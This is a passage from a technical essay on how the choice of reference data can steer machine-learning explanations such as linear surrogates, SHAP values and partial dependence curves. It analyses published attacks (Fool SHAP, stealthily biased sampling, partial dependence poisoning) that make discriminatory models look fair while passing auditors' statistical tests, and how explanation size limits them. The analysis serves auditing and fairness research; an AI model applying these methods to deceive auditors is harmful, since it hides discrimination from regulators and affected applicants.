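A different test, from ordinary regression theory, determines which coefficients a surrogate model can have under some choice of distribution. These coefficients are not averages of pointwise explanations, because a line fitted to a single input has no definite slope.

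Let u(x) be the list of terms in the surrogate and b the list of coefficients. For the bank, u could be (1, wages, savings), with the 1 for the intercept, so k = 3. Least squares chooses b to minimize the average of (f(x) − u(x)ᵀb)² under the reference distribution. At the minimum the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives the estimating equation:

E[u(x) (f(x) − u(x)ᵀb)] = 0

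This means the surrogate's errors must average zero and be uncorrelated with every feature. The solution is unique if the matrix E[u(x)u(x)ᵀ] is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if, for example, every applicant's savings are exactly half their wages, since different pairs of coefficients for the two features then give the same predictions. A distribution is called non-degenerate if its matrix is invertible.

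To obtain particular coefficients b, an analyst can fix them and look for a distribution that satisfies the equation. The left side is then an average of one vector per input, so the hull result applies again. The coefficients are reachable if some non-degenerate distribution makes this average zero. By Carathéodory's theorem, k + 1 inputs are enough to make it zero, but the analyst must check separately that these inputs vary enough to determine the coefficients.

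Take f(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, and fit a line with an intercept. If the reference distribution contains only two inputs, a and c, the line passes through both points of the curve. Its slope is

(c² − a²) / (c − a) = a + c

Every slope strictly between −2 and 2 is therefore reachable. The surrogate's slope is negative when the inputs are −1 and 0, and positive when they are 0 and 1. For a quadratic, a uniform distribution on an interval gives the same slope as the interval's two endpoints. In the insurance example, where the model subtracted x₂², the slopes of −7 on [2, 5] and −10 on [2, 8] are therefore the sums of the endpoints with the sign reversed.

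A larger set of inputs wouldn't extend this range. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that the slope of a least-squares line is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of points, even when the true relationship is curved. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) gives the weights, which are proportional to the squared horizontal distance between the two points. Both results are about regression on data, but they also apply to a surrogate, which is a regression with the model's outputs as the outcomes. For x² on this interval, every pairwise slope lies between −2 and 2, so every weighted average of them does too.

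The slope and intercept together are more restricted than the slope alone. Only a line that crosses the curve at two points of the interval is reachable. A line that stays on one side of the curve is ruled out because its errors can't average zero, and a line that crosses once is ruled out because its errors change sign once, which makes them correlated with x. The lines y = x and y = −x are both reachable, but the line halfway between them, y = 0, is not, because it touches the curve only at x = 0. The reachable set of a surrogate, unlike a convex hull, can therefore exclude points that lie between two of its members.

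With two or more features, a surrogate can even give a non-zero coefficient to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₂² and the reference distribution has three inputs: (1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). On these inputs x₁ equals x₂², so the surrogate fits perfectly with a coefficient of 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. Changing the inputs to (p, −q), (0, 0) and (p, q) gives x₁ a coefficient of q²/p. By choosing p and q, an analyst can make that coefficient any non-zero number, even if both features are confined to a small range. A distribution with independent features makes it zero.

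*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) describes a weighted average of effects that avoids this, where each effect comes from changing one variable with the others held fixed. The three inputs above all have different values of x₂, so no two of them differ only in x₁, and the coefficient on x₁ comes entirely from the curve in x₂. The example also depends on x₁ and x₂ being related in the reference distribution. If an analyst perturbs features independently, a least-squares surrogate gives a feature that the model ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

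### Linear models and surrogates

Steering a linear surrogate is impossible when the model is itself exactly linear in the same terms. If f(x) = u(x)ᵀβ, the estimating equation becomes

E[u(x)u(x)ᵀ] (β − b) = 0

and the only solution under a non-degenerate distribution is b = β. Every such distribution gives the same coefficients, whether it describes students, pensioners or people who don't exist. A model that is not exactly linear on the permitted inputs always allows at least two surrogates. The analyst can fit one exactly through k inputs, find an input that it gets wrong, and exchange that input for one of the k.

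Shapley values for the same linear model still depend on the distribution. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulates credit scores with the formula

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

where each feature is uniform over a range. Li gives the correct Shapley importances as 37.5 for inquiries, 31.25 for history, 25 for utilization and 24 for delinquencies. Each equals the size of the coefficient times a quarter of the feature's range, which is the average size of its attribution. Li's inquiries run from 0 to 10. If the applicants had at most 5, the importance of inquiries would fall to 18.75 and move from first place to last. A linear surrogate would have a coefficient of −15 for inquiries in both cases.

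### A precedent in data poisoning

Security researchers have used the same geometry against training data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to someone else's training data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) examines how many distinct examples such an attack needs if the defender first discards anything that looks anomalous.

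The gradients of the training loss must cancel at the trained parameters, as in the estimating equation above. An attacker can therefore replace one set of poisoned examples with any other that has the same total gradient and get the same parameters. The number of distinct examples needed is at most the Carathéodory number of the set of available gradients, which is the number of points sufficient to express any point in that set's hull. For support vector machines and logistic regression, this number is only 2 if the permitted inputs of each class form a convex set. For one dataset tested, which has 89,527 features, the general theorem would give a bound of nearly 90,000. Repeating a few examples also helps the attacker evade detectors that look for isolated points.

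An analyst who picks the data for a surrogate controls all of it, whereas Koh and colleagues allowed their attacker to add only 3%. But the attacker also chose the labels, while the analyst must use the model's outputs as labels. Real rows of data also don't form a convex set, so the two-example result does not carry over to surrogates, although the general bound does.

### The 2026 theorem on reweighting

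Li also proves a theorem about how badly a fixed explanation can perform when the distribution changes. Li compares a ground-truth model with a simpler model built from the explanation. Both have a loss between 0 and B, and their average losses on the original distribution P differ by at most ε₀. The theorem assumes that in some region A, the simpler model's average loss is at least δ higher than the ground-truth model's.

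The new distribution mixes P with its own restriction to A:

P̃ = (1 − λ) P + λ P(· | A)

Under P̃, the simpler model's average loss exceeds the ground-truth model's by at least λδ − ε₀, because the excess loss is at least −ε₀ on the first part of the mixture and at least δ on the second. P̃ and the original distribution differ by at most λ in the probability they give to any event. Setting λ = (Δ + ε₀)/δ makes the excess at least Δ.

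Suppose B is 1, the losses of the simpler model and the ground-truth model differ by at most 0.01 on P, and the simpler model's loss is 0.5 higher in region A. Shifting 12% of the weight to A (λ = 0.12) then guarantees that the simpler model's average loss is at least 0.05 higher than the ground-truth model's. Li says in a plain-language summary that such a shift leaves the ground-truth model unchanged. The model is the same, but under the theorem its average loss can change by up to λB, which is 0.12 here. Because this is larger than the guaranteed gap of 0.05, the theorem alone does not establish that a small shift harms only the explanation.

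The claim holds when the task is to imitate a model's own outputs, because the model then has no error on any input and all the loss comes from the surrogate. In the earlier example, f(x) = x², with inputs uniform on [−1, 1], the best line is flat at a height of ⅓ and has a mean squared error of 0.089. Moving 30% of the weight to inputs within 0.1 of either end raises that line's error to 0.161. Refitting the surrogate gives another flat line, at a height of about 0.50. The shift raised the old surrogate's error but did not change the slope of the best line, so the theorem does not establish which explanations an analyst can produce by choosing a distribution.

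The theorem also assumes that region A exists. Li argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs, which is reasonable for complex models. But a linear surrogate of an exactly linear model has no region where it is wrong, even if the model came from a neural network with thousands of parameters. The theorem also doesn't cover a list of attributions for one applicant, unless someone specifies how to turn it into predictions for others.

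Li concludes that analysts should collect many explanations and combine them. The combination may well be more accurate, but the same theorem applies if the result is a single simplified predictor that errs in some region.

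## How the dimension of the explanation limits steering

Some explanations can be produced only with a reference distribution very different from the real population. The difference required depends partly on the explanation's dimension, k. A company can often change one attribution by reweighting its data slightly, but to change a hundred independent attributions by the same amount each, it needs data that barely resemble the original.

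### Counting the constraints

A reference distribution over n inputs consists of n weights that add up to 1, so an analyst can choose n − 1 of them freely. If the explanation is an average of pointwise explanations, requiring k independent reported numbers to take given values puts k linear equations on the weights and leaves n − 1 − k free choices. The moving company in the hiring example could compare its applicant with four kinds of people, so it had three free choices. Fixing the attribution to being male leaves two, and fixing the attribution to lifting as well leaves one.

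A company rarely runs out of degrees of freedom. With 1,000 rows of data and ten attributions to fix, 989 remain, and the company can reach any target in the convex hull of the pointwise explanations. But each additional attribution it fixes rules out some distributions, possibly including those closest to the real data, so the smallest change that reaches the target either grows or stays the same.

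Only independent numbers count towards k. For most models, a partial dependence curve evaluated at 20 wage levels has 20 heights that can move separately. For the bank's formula, all 20 follow from the group's average savings, so steering one height determines the rest. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, a model that returns 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The partial dependence curve for x₁ has only two heights, the probability that x₂ is positive and the probability that it is negative, so a finer grid would add no constraints. If x₂ is uniform between −1 and 1, the curve is flat at ½. If x₂ is uniform between −1 and 3, the curve jumps from ¼ to ¾ at zero.

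### The smallest change that reaches a target

Let Q be the honest reference distribution, φ(r) the list of k pointwise values for input r, and t the list of values the company wants to report. The company looks for a distribution P whose averages equal t and whose KL divergence from Q is as small as possible:

minimize KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)] subject to E_P[φ] = t

The standard method gives each of the k constraints a multiplier, collected in a list λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight P(r) to zero makes log(P(r)/Q(r)) equal to λᵀφ(r) plus a constant, so

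P(r) = Q(r) exp(λᵀφ(r)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = E_Q[exp(λᵀφ)]

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. To raise an average, the company gives more weight to inputs with high pointwise values, and it adjusts λ until the averages equal t. The KL divergence is then λᵀt − log Z(λ). No other distribution that reaches the target is closer to Q. Since log(P/Q) is a linear function of φ, it has the same average under every distribution R that reaches the target, and this gives

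KL(R‖Q) = KL(R‖P) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term on the right is positive unless R and P are the same.

Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, prove that, for a fixed model and a finite test set, a unique solution exists if the target is a weighted average of the pointwise values with every weight positive and no reported number is a linear function of the others on the test set. The solution keeps the original rows and changes only their weights. It is quick to compute because the problem is convex and has only k unknowns. Bachoc and colleagues use the method to explain models, for example by raising a feature's average and recording how the error rate changes. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, use the same theorem to show how a company could make an unfair classifier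 look fair.

In the hiring example, suppose the honest background gives each of the four kinds of applicant a weight of 25%, so the attribution to being male is 0.375. The company wants to report 0.2. Tilting raises the weight of each kind of man to 35% and lowers the weight of women who lift poorly to 19% and of women who lift well to 10%. The KL divergence is 0.099.

For small shifts there is a simpler formula. If μ is the list of honest averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the pointwise values under Q, then log Z(λ) is approximately λᵀμ + ½λᵀΣλ. The best λ is therefore close to Σ⁻¹(t − μ), and

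KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ (t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ)

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. In the hiring example it gives 0.089, slightly below the exact value of 0.099.

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) prove the formula for a single average and show that it is exact when the values are Gaussian. They use s = exp(−KL) to measure how far a population must shift before a statistical finding loses its sign, where KL is the smallest divergence that brings the average to zero. They suggest treating s above 0.6 as an indication of instability. If pointwise attributions are Gaussian, s is above 0.6 whenever their average is within about one standard deviation of zero.

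Attributions on real data can be much closer to zero than that. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, the average attribution to the hour was only 3 rentals. Single comparisons have a standard deviation of about 130, if Merrick and Taly computed their confidence interval in the usual way. A shift with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 would then bring the average to zero. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) makes the same point about statistical parameters in general, that a very small shift is usually enough to change their sign if shifts of any kind are allowed.

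A literature search found no published theorem that links the number of quantities in an explanation to how hard it is to steer. The nearest results bound the effect of a given shift. Baniecki and colleagues show that no point on a partial dependence curve can move by more than 2B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features, where B is the largest absolute prediction. For explanations that change smoothly with the input, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds the drift of the average explanation by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between inputs. Li's theorem concerns the error of a fixed explanation and does not involve its dimension. The argument that dimension limits steering therefore relies on standard results about tilting, applied here to explanations.

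### Moving every attribution at once

Suppose the k pointwise attributions are independent across background rows, each Gaussian with variance 1, and the company wants to raise every average by 0.5. Tilting a Gaussian moves its mean without changing its shape, so each attribution adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 to the KL divergence, for a total of k/8. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is 2Φ(√k/4) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

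| Number of attributions raised by 0.5 | KL divergence | Total variation distance | Correct guesses from one row | Upper bound on the chance with 100 honest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 60% | 4 in a million |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 79% | 1 in 10⁵⁴ |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0.99 | 99% | 1 in 10⁵⁴² |

The fourth column shows how often an auditor who knows both distributions would correctly guess which one a row came from, given the pointwise attributions for that row. If the two distributions are equally likely beforehand, she would be right only slightly more than half the time with one steered attribution, but almost always with a hundred.

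The last column gives the probability that an honestly drawn random sample of 100 rows, SHAP's usual limit, reaches the target by chance. The Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on such probabilities, is exp(−n × KL) for n rows. For one attribution, the bound is exp(−12.5), just under 4 in a million, and the exact probability is about 0.3 in a million.

A company could draw honest samples repeatedly and submit the most favourable one. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) call this brute force and expect it to need an enormous number of draws, because the attribution from an honest sample stays close to its value for the whole population. In the Gaussian example, drawing a million samples of 100 rows would give the company about a one in four chance of moving one attribution by 0.5. Moving ten attributions that far at once would be practically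 impossible. Small shifts are much easier, since one honest sample in six raises a single attribution by at least 0.1. A shift that size may reorder features with similar attributions, as Hwang and colleagues observed when they reran SHAP with new samples.

The sample size appears in the exponent of the bound, so larger samples make a given shift easier to detect. Lafargue and colleagues measured this for the disparate impact ratio, which divides the rate of favourable decisions in one group by the rate in the other. Regulators often expect at least 0.8. To raise the ratio, the company fixes two averages for each group, the share of people who belong to it and the share who both belong to it and get a favourable decision. The two group shares add up to 1, so only three of the four averages are independent. The researchers then looked for the highest ratio a sample could show while passing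 seven statistical tests of whether it was representative.

On a census income dataset with a true ratio of 0.30, the best undetected sample reached 0.54 when it contained 10% of the data, but only 0.42 when it contained 20%. On a dataset about public health coverage, the ratio rose from 0.32 to 0.35 with the smaller samples and did not rise with the larger ones. But on a bank fraud dataset, it rose from 0.35 to 1 with the smaller samples and to 0.80 with the larger ones. Lafargue and colleagues explain that only about 1% of the outcomes in this dataset are positive, so the company needs to change very little. A larger sample therefore helps limit steering, but it doesn't protect an explanation with few quantities on every dataset.

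The k/8 formula depends heavily on the attributions being independent. When they are, shifting 100 attributions by 0.5 each takes a KL divergence of 12.5. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.5, raising half of them and lowering the other half takes 25, but raising all 100 takes only about 0.25, because rows with one high attribution tend to have many. An auditor who only counts the attributions in a report could therefore badly overestimate how hard the report is to steer.

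### Steering one feature in a long explanation

A company accused of discrimination may care about only one attribution, such as the one for gender. If it lets all the others move freely, it faces a single constraint, so a longer explanation is no harder to steer. In the Gaussian example, moving the gender attribution by 0.5 takes a KL divergence of 0.125 whether the explanation covers one feature or a hundred.

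The other attributions may drift, however. In the hiring example, the tilted background that lowers the attribution to being male from 0.375 to 0.2 also raises the attribution to lifting from 0.375 to 0.45. An auditor who knows the honest value for lifting could notice the change, so the company may want to hold that attribution in place. Under the small-shift formula, holding all the others at their honest values multiplies the KL divergence by

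1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of variance in the steered feature's pointwise attributions that a linear regression on the others accounts for. Holding the attribution to lifting at 0.375 raises the exact cost only from 0.099 to 0.113, because the two attributions are only moderately correlated.

Holding the other attributions fixed increases the required KL divergence much more when the correlation is strong. Suppose two Gaussian attributions have unit variance and a correlation of −0.9. Raising the first by 0.5 requires a divergence of 0.125 nats if the second can fall by 0.45. Keeping the second at its original value requires 0.66 nats, about 5.3 times as much, and raises the total variation distance from 0.20 to 0.43. If Gaussian attributions are independent, R² is zero and holding the others fixed doesn't increase the divergence, however many there are.

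An auditor can also overestimate the protection by assuming that the company must hold the other numbers fixed. Gupta and Rothenhäusler discuss this problem for a single regression coefficient. Finding the smallest shift means searching over every value the other coefficients might take, which is a difficult non-convex problem. Holding the others at their estimated values is simpler, but it can make the required shift look larger than it is. They therefore warn that this version of their measure can't be used to certify stability.

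*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) calculates each feature's lowest and highest SHAP scores across all distributions in an uncertainty region. The company can use these intervals to answer its question about one feature at a time. They don't show which combinations of scores are possible, because different features may reach their extremes under different distributions. In the hiring example, either attribution can reach 1, but no single distribution brings both to 1.

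A long explanation is therefore most useful to an auditor who has an independent estimate of the other attributions, because without one she can't tell whether they have changed. A list of the top three features gives her even less to check, because the company only has to push gender off the list.

### The Shapley sum rule

As in the loan example, Shapley attributions add up to the average output on the foreground minus the average output on the background. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the company gives the auditor the model's outputs for everyone in its dataset, separately for the two groups it will compare. She can then calculate both averages, and therefore the attributions' total, before she sees any of them. With d features, the company can choose at most d − 1 attributions, because the known total determines the last one.

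In the hiring example, the average score of the uniform background is 0.25, so the attributions must add up to 0.75. If the auditor knows this, a company that lowers the attribution to being male to 0.2 must raise the attribution to lifting from 0.375 to 0.55, whatever background it uses. The KL divergence is then 0.128, compared with 0.099 when the average score could also change.

The sum rule can prevent the easiest form of steering. When 100 attributions have pairwise correlations of 0.5, raising them all is easy, but it also changes their total by 50. An auditor who knows the average outputs would see that the total is wrong. The company could then only shift credit between features, which is much harder in this example.

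The rule does not prevent such transfers, which may be all a company needs to hide discrimination. Laberge and colleagues consider a company that argues that the difference in outcomes between two groups comes from acceptable features rather than the sensitive one, gender. Moving credit from gender to those features leaves the total unchanged.

### Richer surrogates and their residuals

For surrogate models, a longer explanation can limit steering in a second way, by imitating the model more closely. Let β_Q be the coefficients of a surrogate fitted to the honest distribution, and let r_Q(x) = f(x) − u(x)ᵀβ_Q be its residual, the part of the model's output that it misses. The coefficients under a steered distribution P are

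β_P = E_P[uuᵀ]⁻¹ E_P[u f]

Replacing f with uᵀβ_Q + r_Q and subtracting β_Q gives

β_P − β_Q = E_P[uuᵀ]⁻¹ E_P[u r_Q]

The right side is the result of fitting the same terms to the honest surrogate's residuals on the steered data. If those residuals are zero on all permitted inputs, steering cannot change the coefficients.

If a surrogate for the bank's formula, f(w, s) = w × s / 20, has only an intercept, wages and savings as terms, it misses the interaction between the two features. If wages and savings are independent, its coefficient on wages equals the slope of the partial dependence curve, which the bank can change by choosing a group with different average savings. With the product of wages and savings as a fourth term, the surrogate fits the formula exactly. The coefficient on the product is then 0.05 and the others are zero under every non-degenerate distribution.

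Gupta and Rothenhäusler reach a similar conclusion about regression on data. When only the input distribution changes, linear coefficients are stable if a linear model describes the average outcome well. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with almost identical regression lines. In the first, the points scatter around a line, and no change in the input distribution alone brings the slope to zero. In the second, the points follow a curve, and a change in the input distribution with a KL divergence of about 0.46 is enough to bring the slope to zero.

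A surrogate's coefficients can be unstable even when its residual is small. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 cos(100x) is a straight line with a fine ripple, and the line y = x is within 0.01 of f everywhere. But if the reference distribution contains only two inputs very close together, the surrogate's slope can be almost anything between 0 and 2. If the inputs have a standard deviation of at least 0.5, the slope can differ from 1 by at most 0.02.

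Small residuals give a firmer guarantee about predictions. If the honest surrogate's error is at most ε on every permitted input, its predictions and the steered surrogate's differ by at most ε in root mean square over the steered distribution. An auditor can also require every honest input to keep at least a fraction c of its original weight. The root-mean-square difference over the honest population is then at most ε/√c. For example, if ε is 0.05 and c is 1/4, the difference is at most 0.1.

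### Explanation size and readability

Longer surrogates are harder to read. The bank's four-term surrogate is exact, but its coefficients on wages and savings are both zero. An applicant who wants to know how much a higher wage would help has to multiply 0.05 by her savings. The three-term surrogate gives her a single number for wages, but the bank can change that number by choosing the group.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) studies this trade-off with algorithmic information theory, which measures the size of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves a version of Li's claim that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. So if the model is complex, a surrogate short enough for people to read will usually have some residual. The theorem does not show how large the residual is, or whether a company could find a plausible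 distribution that exploits it.

Another of Rao's theorems gives an upper bound on the size needed for an average error of at most δ. It assumes that the model's output changes at a limited rate as its inputs change. The bound grows in proportion to

(1/δ)^m × log(1/δ)

where m is the intrinsic dimension of the data, meaning roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. Data with 1,000 features may lie close to a surface with only 10 dimensions. The exponent is then 10 rather than 1,000.

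The proof covers the data with small boxes, and the explanation gives one constant output for each box. Such an explanation is hard to steer because, if an analyst sets each constant to the average output in its box, no reweighting can move it outside the range of outputs there. When every output in a box is within δ of the output at a fixed point in the box, the honest and steered constants differ by at most 2δ, as long as both distributions give the box some weight. This protection applies only near the data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) points out that training does not determine how a model's output changes in directions leading away from the data.

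Halving δ multiplies the number of boxes by 4 if the data have two intrinsic dimensions and by 1,024 if they have ten. With ten dimensions and boxes a tenth as wide as the data, the explanation could need ten billion constants, far more than anyone could read. But this is an upper bound, and a different kind of explanation may be much shorter. For example, the bank's formula needs only one interaction term, but approximating it with boxes would take many constants.

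Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That is plausible for very complex models, but Rao represents human understanding by a limit on program length and does not test what people can read. The trade-off is also less severe when the auditor and the applicant receive different explanations. A bank could give the auditor all the attributions, the average outputs and a detailed surrogate, while giving the applicant a short summary based on the same reference distribution.

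## Attacks that choose the data and leave the model unchanged

Researchers have built working attacks that change an explanation by manipulating only the data, and have tested some of them against statistical checks that an auditor might run. Some attacks select from real records, while others alter the records. This difference affects how far an explanation can move and how an auditor could detect the attack.

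### Selecting real records to fake fairness

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed how a company could choose a biased sample that looks honestly drawn. In the paper's scenario, the company wants to prove that its decisions are fair without publishing all its data, so it releases a sample of past cases with its decisions. Anyone can use this sample to calculate the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

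A crude way to close the gap is to sort the cases by gender and decision, then draw as many from each category as a fair record would contain. An auditor could catch this by checking other features such as income, because a sample with too many approved women will usually contain too many women with high incomes. Fukuchi and colleagues also fix the number of cases in each category, but they choose cases that keep the sample's feature distribution as close as possible to that of the full data in Wasserstein distance. In effect, women who only just qualified for a loan replace women who only just missed out, so the income distribution hardly changes.

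Fukuchi and colleagues simulated a lender with a true gap of 0.2. The lender's samples of 200 cases, chosen from 1,000, had gaps below 0.1. The auditor compared incomes in each sample with incomes in an independent reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. In the setting that worked best for the lender, the test flagged about 5% of the biased samples, the same rate as for honest ones. The researchers also used COMPAS, a public dataset of risk scores for defendants in Florida. Biased samples of 2,000 records had a smaller gap between black and white defendants, and in the best setting they were no further from a reference sample than honest samples were.

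These results depend partly on weak tests. Fukuchi and colleagues found that tests designed for many features at once had very little power, so the researchers only compared distances on real data. They also proved an upper limit on how much better than chance an auditor can do with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The limit falls as the Wasserstein distance falls, but it contains a factor that grows with the sample size, so it does not guarantee that a large biased sample would escape detection.

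### Fool SHAP

Laberge and colleagues applied biased sampling to Shapley values. In the audit described earlier, the auditor has everyone's outputs, and the company attributes women's lower average output to acceptable features, such as physical strength. This could be true, since two models can have the same gap even if only one of them uses gender directly.

The auditor checks the claim by explaining the gap with Shapley values. She uses the women as the foreground and the men as the background, so the attributions add up to the gap. To protect privacy, the company hands over only a sample of each group, and it lets her run the model on any input. She calculates the attributions herself with the standard SHAP software. Her calculation is correct, but the company chose the sample of men dishonestly.

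The company draws the women at random. For each man j in its data, it calculates cⱼ, the attribution to gender when the sampled women are compared with him alone. If it then samples the men with weights ωⱼ, the auditor's result approaches

Σ over j of ωⱼ × cⱼ

as the sample of men grows. This is linear in the weights because one man's weight has no effect on another man's cⱼ. In its present form, the attack does not apply to conditional attributions, which are not averages of this kind.

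The company can change the attribution only if the values of cⱼ differ, which requires a model in which gender interacts with other features. If being male adds the same amount to every output, every cⱼ is equal and selecting different men doesn't change the attribution.

Suppose the moving company from the earlier example also hires anyone with a forklift licence. The model returns 1 for men who lift well and for anyone with a licence, and 0 for everyone else. The auditor wants to explain the score of 0 given to a woman who lifts well but has no licence. The background contains two kinds of men, all of whom score 1.

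| Man in the background | Attribution to gender | Attribution to lifting | Attribution to the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts well, no licence | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts poorly, has a licence | −⅓ | +⅙ | −⅚ |

With equal numbers of each, gender gets −⅔. If the company sends only men with licences, gender gets −⅓ and the licence gets most of the attribution. The outputs are all 1 in both cases, so an auditor who checks only the outputs sees no difference. She could still notice that every man in the sample has a forklift licence.

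Real data contain few people with exactly equal outputs, so the company has to accept some change in them. Laberge and colleagues choose the weights that minimize

± Σ over j of ωⱼcⱼ + λ × W(ω)

where the sign makes the honest attribution positive. W(ω) is the Wasserstein distance between the outputs of the reweighted men and those of all the men. Moving weight from one man to another costs the difference between their outputs, so exchanges between men with similar outputs cost almost nothing. A large λ keeps the outputs close to the truth, while a small λ allows a larger fall in the attribution. This is a linear program, so a computer can find the best weights without trying every possible sample.

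Fukuchi and colleagues measured distance between features because the company in their scenario wanted to change the fairness gap. In the SHAP audit, the auditor already knows the gap, so the company leaves it roughly as it is and changes how the attributions divide it among the features.

### How much the attack achieved

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, with 200 records in each sample. They measured how much the attribution to the sensitive feature shrank.

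| Dataset | Records | Sensitive feature | Gap in average output | Median reduction in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,150 | Race | 0.11 to 0.12 | About 90% |
| Marketing (bank deposits) | 41,175 | Age between 30 and 60 | 0.10 to 0.11 | About 90% |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | Gender | 0.19 to 0.20 | About 50% |
| Communities (violent crime) | 1,994 | At least 90% white residents | 0.50 to 0.54 | About 50% |

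The attack achieved less on the two datasets with the larger gaps, although four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. Results also varied within a dataset, and the most successful attack on Adult and Communities achieved about 90%. In one Adult example, gender went from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative. Brute-force sampling achieved less on every dataset in the same time.

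The auditor used two tests to check whether each sample was a random draw from its group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the distribution of the sample's outputs with that of an honest sample, and a Wald test compared their average with the average for the whole group. Together, the tests raised false alarms on 3.8% to 5.0% of honest samples, as intended, but they consistently failed to detect the attack.

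This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the tests examine only the outputs, which the attack is designed to preserve. The simulated company also knows which tests the auditor will run. The samples are also small. If a group's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the Wald test rejects the average of 200 outputs only if it is off by about 0.053 or more, nearly half the gap on COMPAS. Larger samples should make the attack easier to detect, as they did for the fairness ratio in Lafargue and colleagues' experiments.

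The attack is also less effective when the auditor treats several features as sensitive. In the Adult data, marital status and relationship can reveal gender, for example when someone is listed as a wife, so an auditor who looked only at gender could miss their influence. Laberge and colleagues extended their method to reduce the combined size of the attributions for all three features. In preliminary tests on six models, two of the attributions shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

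Large datasets used to offer some protection, because the original algorithm's running time grows faster than the square of the number of records. For Adult and Marketing, Laberge and colleagues had to calculate weights on five subsamples of 2,000 records and average them. *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Yamamoto and Hara, 2025) presents a version of Fukuchi and colleagues' method that is about ten times faster on large datasets and produces fake evidence of similar quality. Yamamoto and Hara tested it on fairness measures, but running time is now a poor reason to trust a sample from a large dataset.

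### Altering the records behind a partial dependence curve

Altering records can produce explanations that no weighted average over the real records could. In the loan example, the slope of the partial dependence curve for wages is average savings divided by 20. If the real applicants' savings range from 5 to 80, selecting among them can give any slope from 0.25 to 4. If the bank instead replaces everyone's savings with zero, the partial dependence and ALE curves both become flat, and wages appear not to matter.

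*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) tested such alterations on trained models. The developer gives the auditor an altered dataset, which the auditor uses to draw the partial dependence curve. The attack changes only columns other than the feature on the horizontal axis. The goal can be a particular curve or the largest possible change from the original one. One version of the attack uses the model's gradients. The other is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters copies of the dataset and keeps those whose curves come closest to the goal. This version needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

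One of their examples is a support vector machine that predicts heart disease from 13 features. They altered only resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, and produced one curve in which the prediction rose with age and another in which it fell. They also altered three features to hide the influence of sex, so that the average prediction was about 0.5 for both men and women. Another alteration exaggerated the influence of sex, which someone might do to discredit a model.

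The altered data looked similar to the original. The Jensen–Shannon distance between them, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged 0.021 to 0.027 across the features. But an average can stay low when two features change a lot and the rest don't change. Comparing one feature at a time also misses unlikely combinations, such as an 80-year-old with the maximum heart rate of a teenager.

The curves also moved little. When Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek tried to change the shape of the age curve as much as possible, the mean squared change for the support vector machine was 0.00045, which corresponds to about 2 percentage points. The age example therefore probably reversed a fairly flat curve. For a linear model, which has no interactions, the shape hardly changed. For gradient-boosted trees, the change grew from about 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points as the number of trees rose from 10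 to 320. For random forests, it fell from 0.8 to 0.4 points, perhaps because averaging more trees smooths out the irregularities of each.

They also tested whether more input features make a curve easier to manipulate. They added columns of random noise to the data, trained neural networks on the result and attacked each network. The table gives the mean squared change in the curve, in millionths for the heart data and thousandths for a simulated regression problem.

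| Network | Heart, no noise columns | Heart, 8 noise columns | Simulated, no noise columns | Simulated, 8 noise columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 128 units | 6 | 25 | 54 | 39 |
| 2 layers of 32 units | 32 | 125 | 100 | 204 |
| 3 layers of 32 units | 41 | 227 | 98 | 176 |

The change usually grew as columns were added, though the single-layer network on the simulated data was an exception. A fourfold increase in the squared change means the curve moved about twice as far. Extra columns give the attacker more numbers to alter, and a network that has fitted the noise responds to them. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because each added column also meant training a new network.

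A higher explanation dimension, k, can limit steering in a way that more input features do not. A company that only reweights real records also gains no extra freedom from more input features, since it still has one weight per record.

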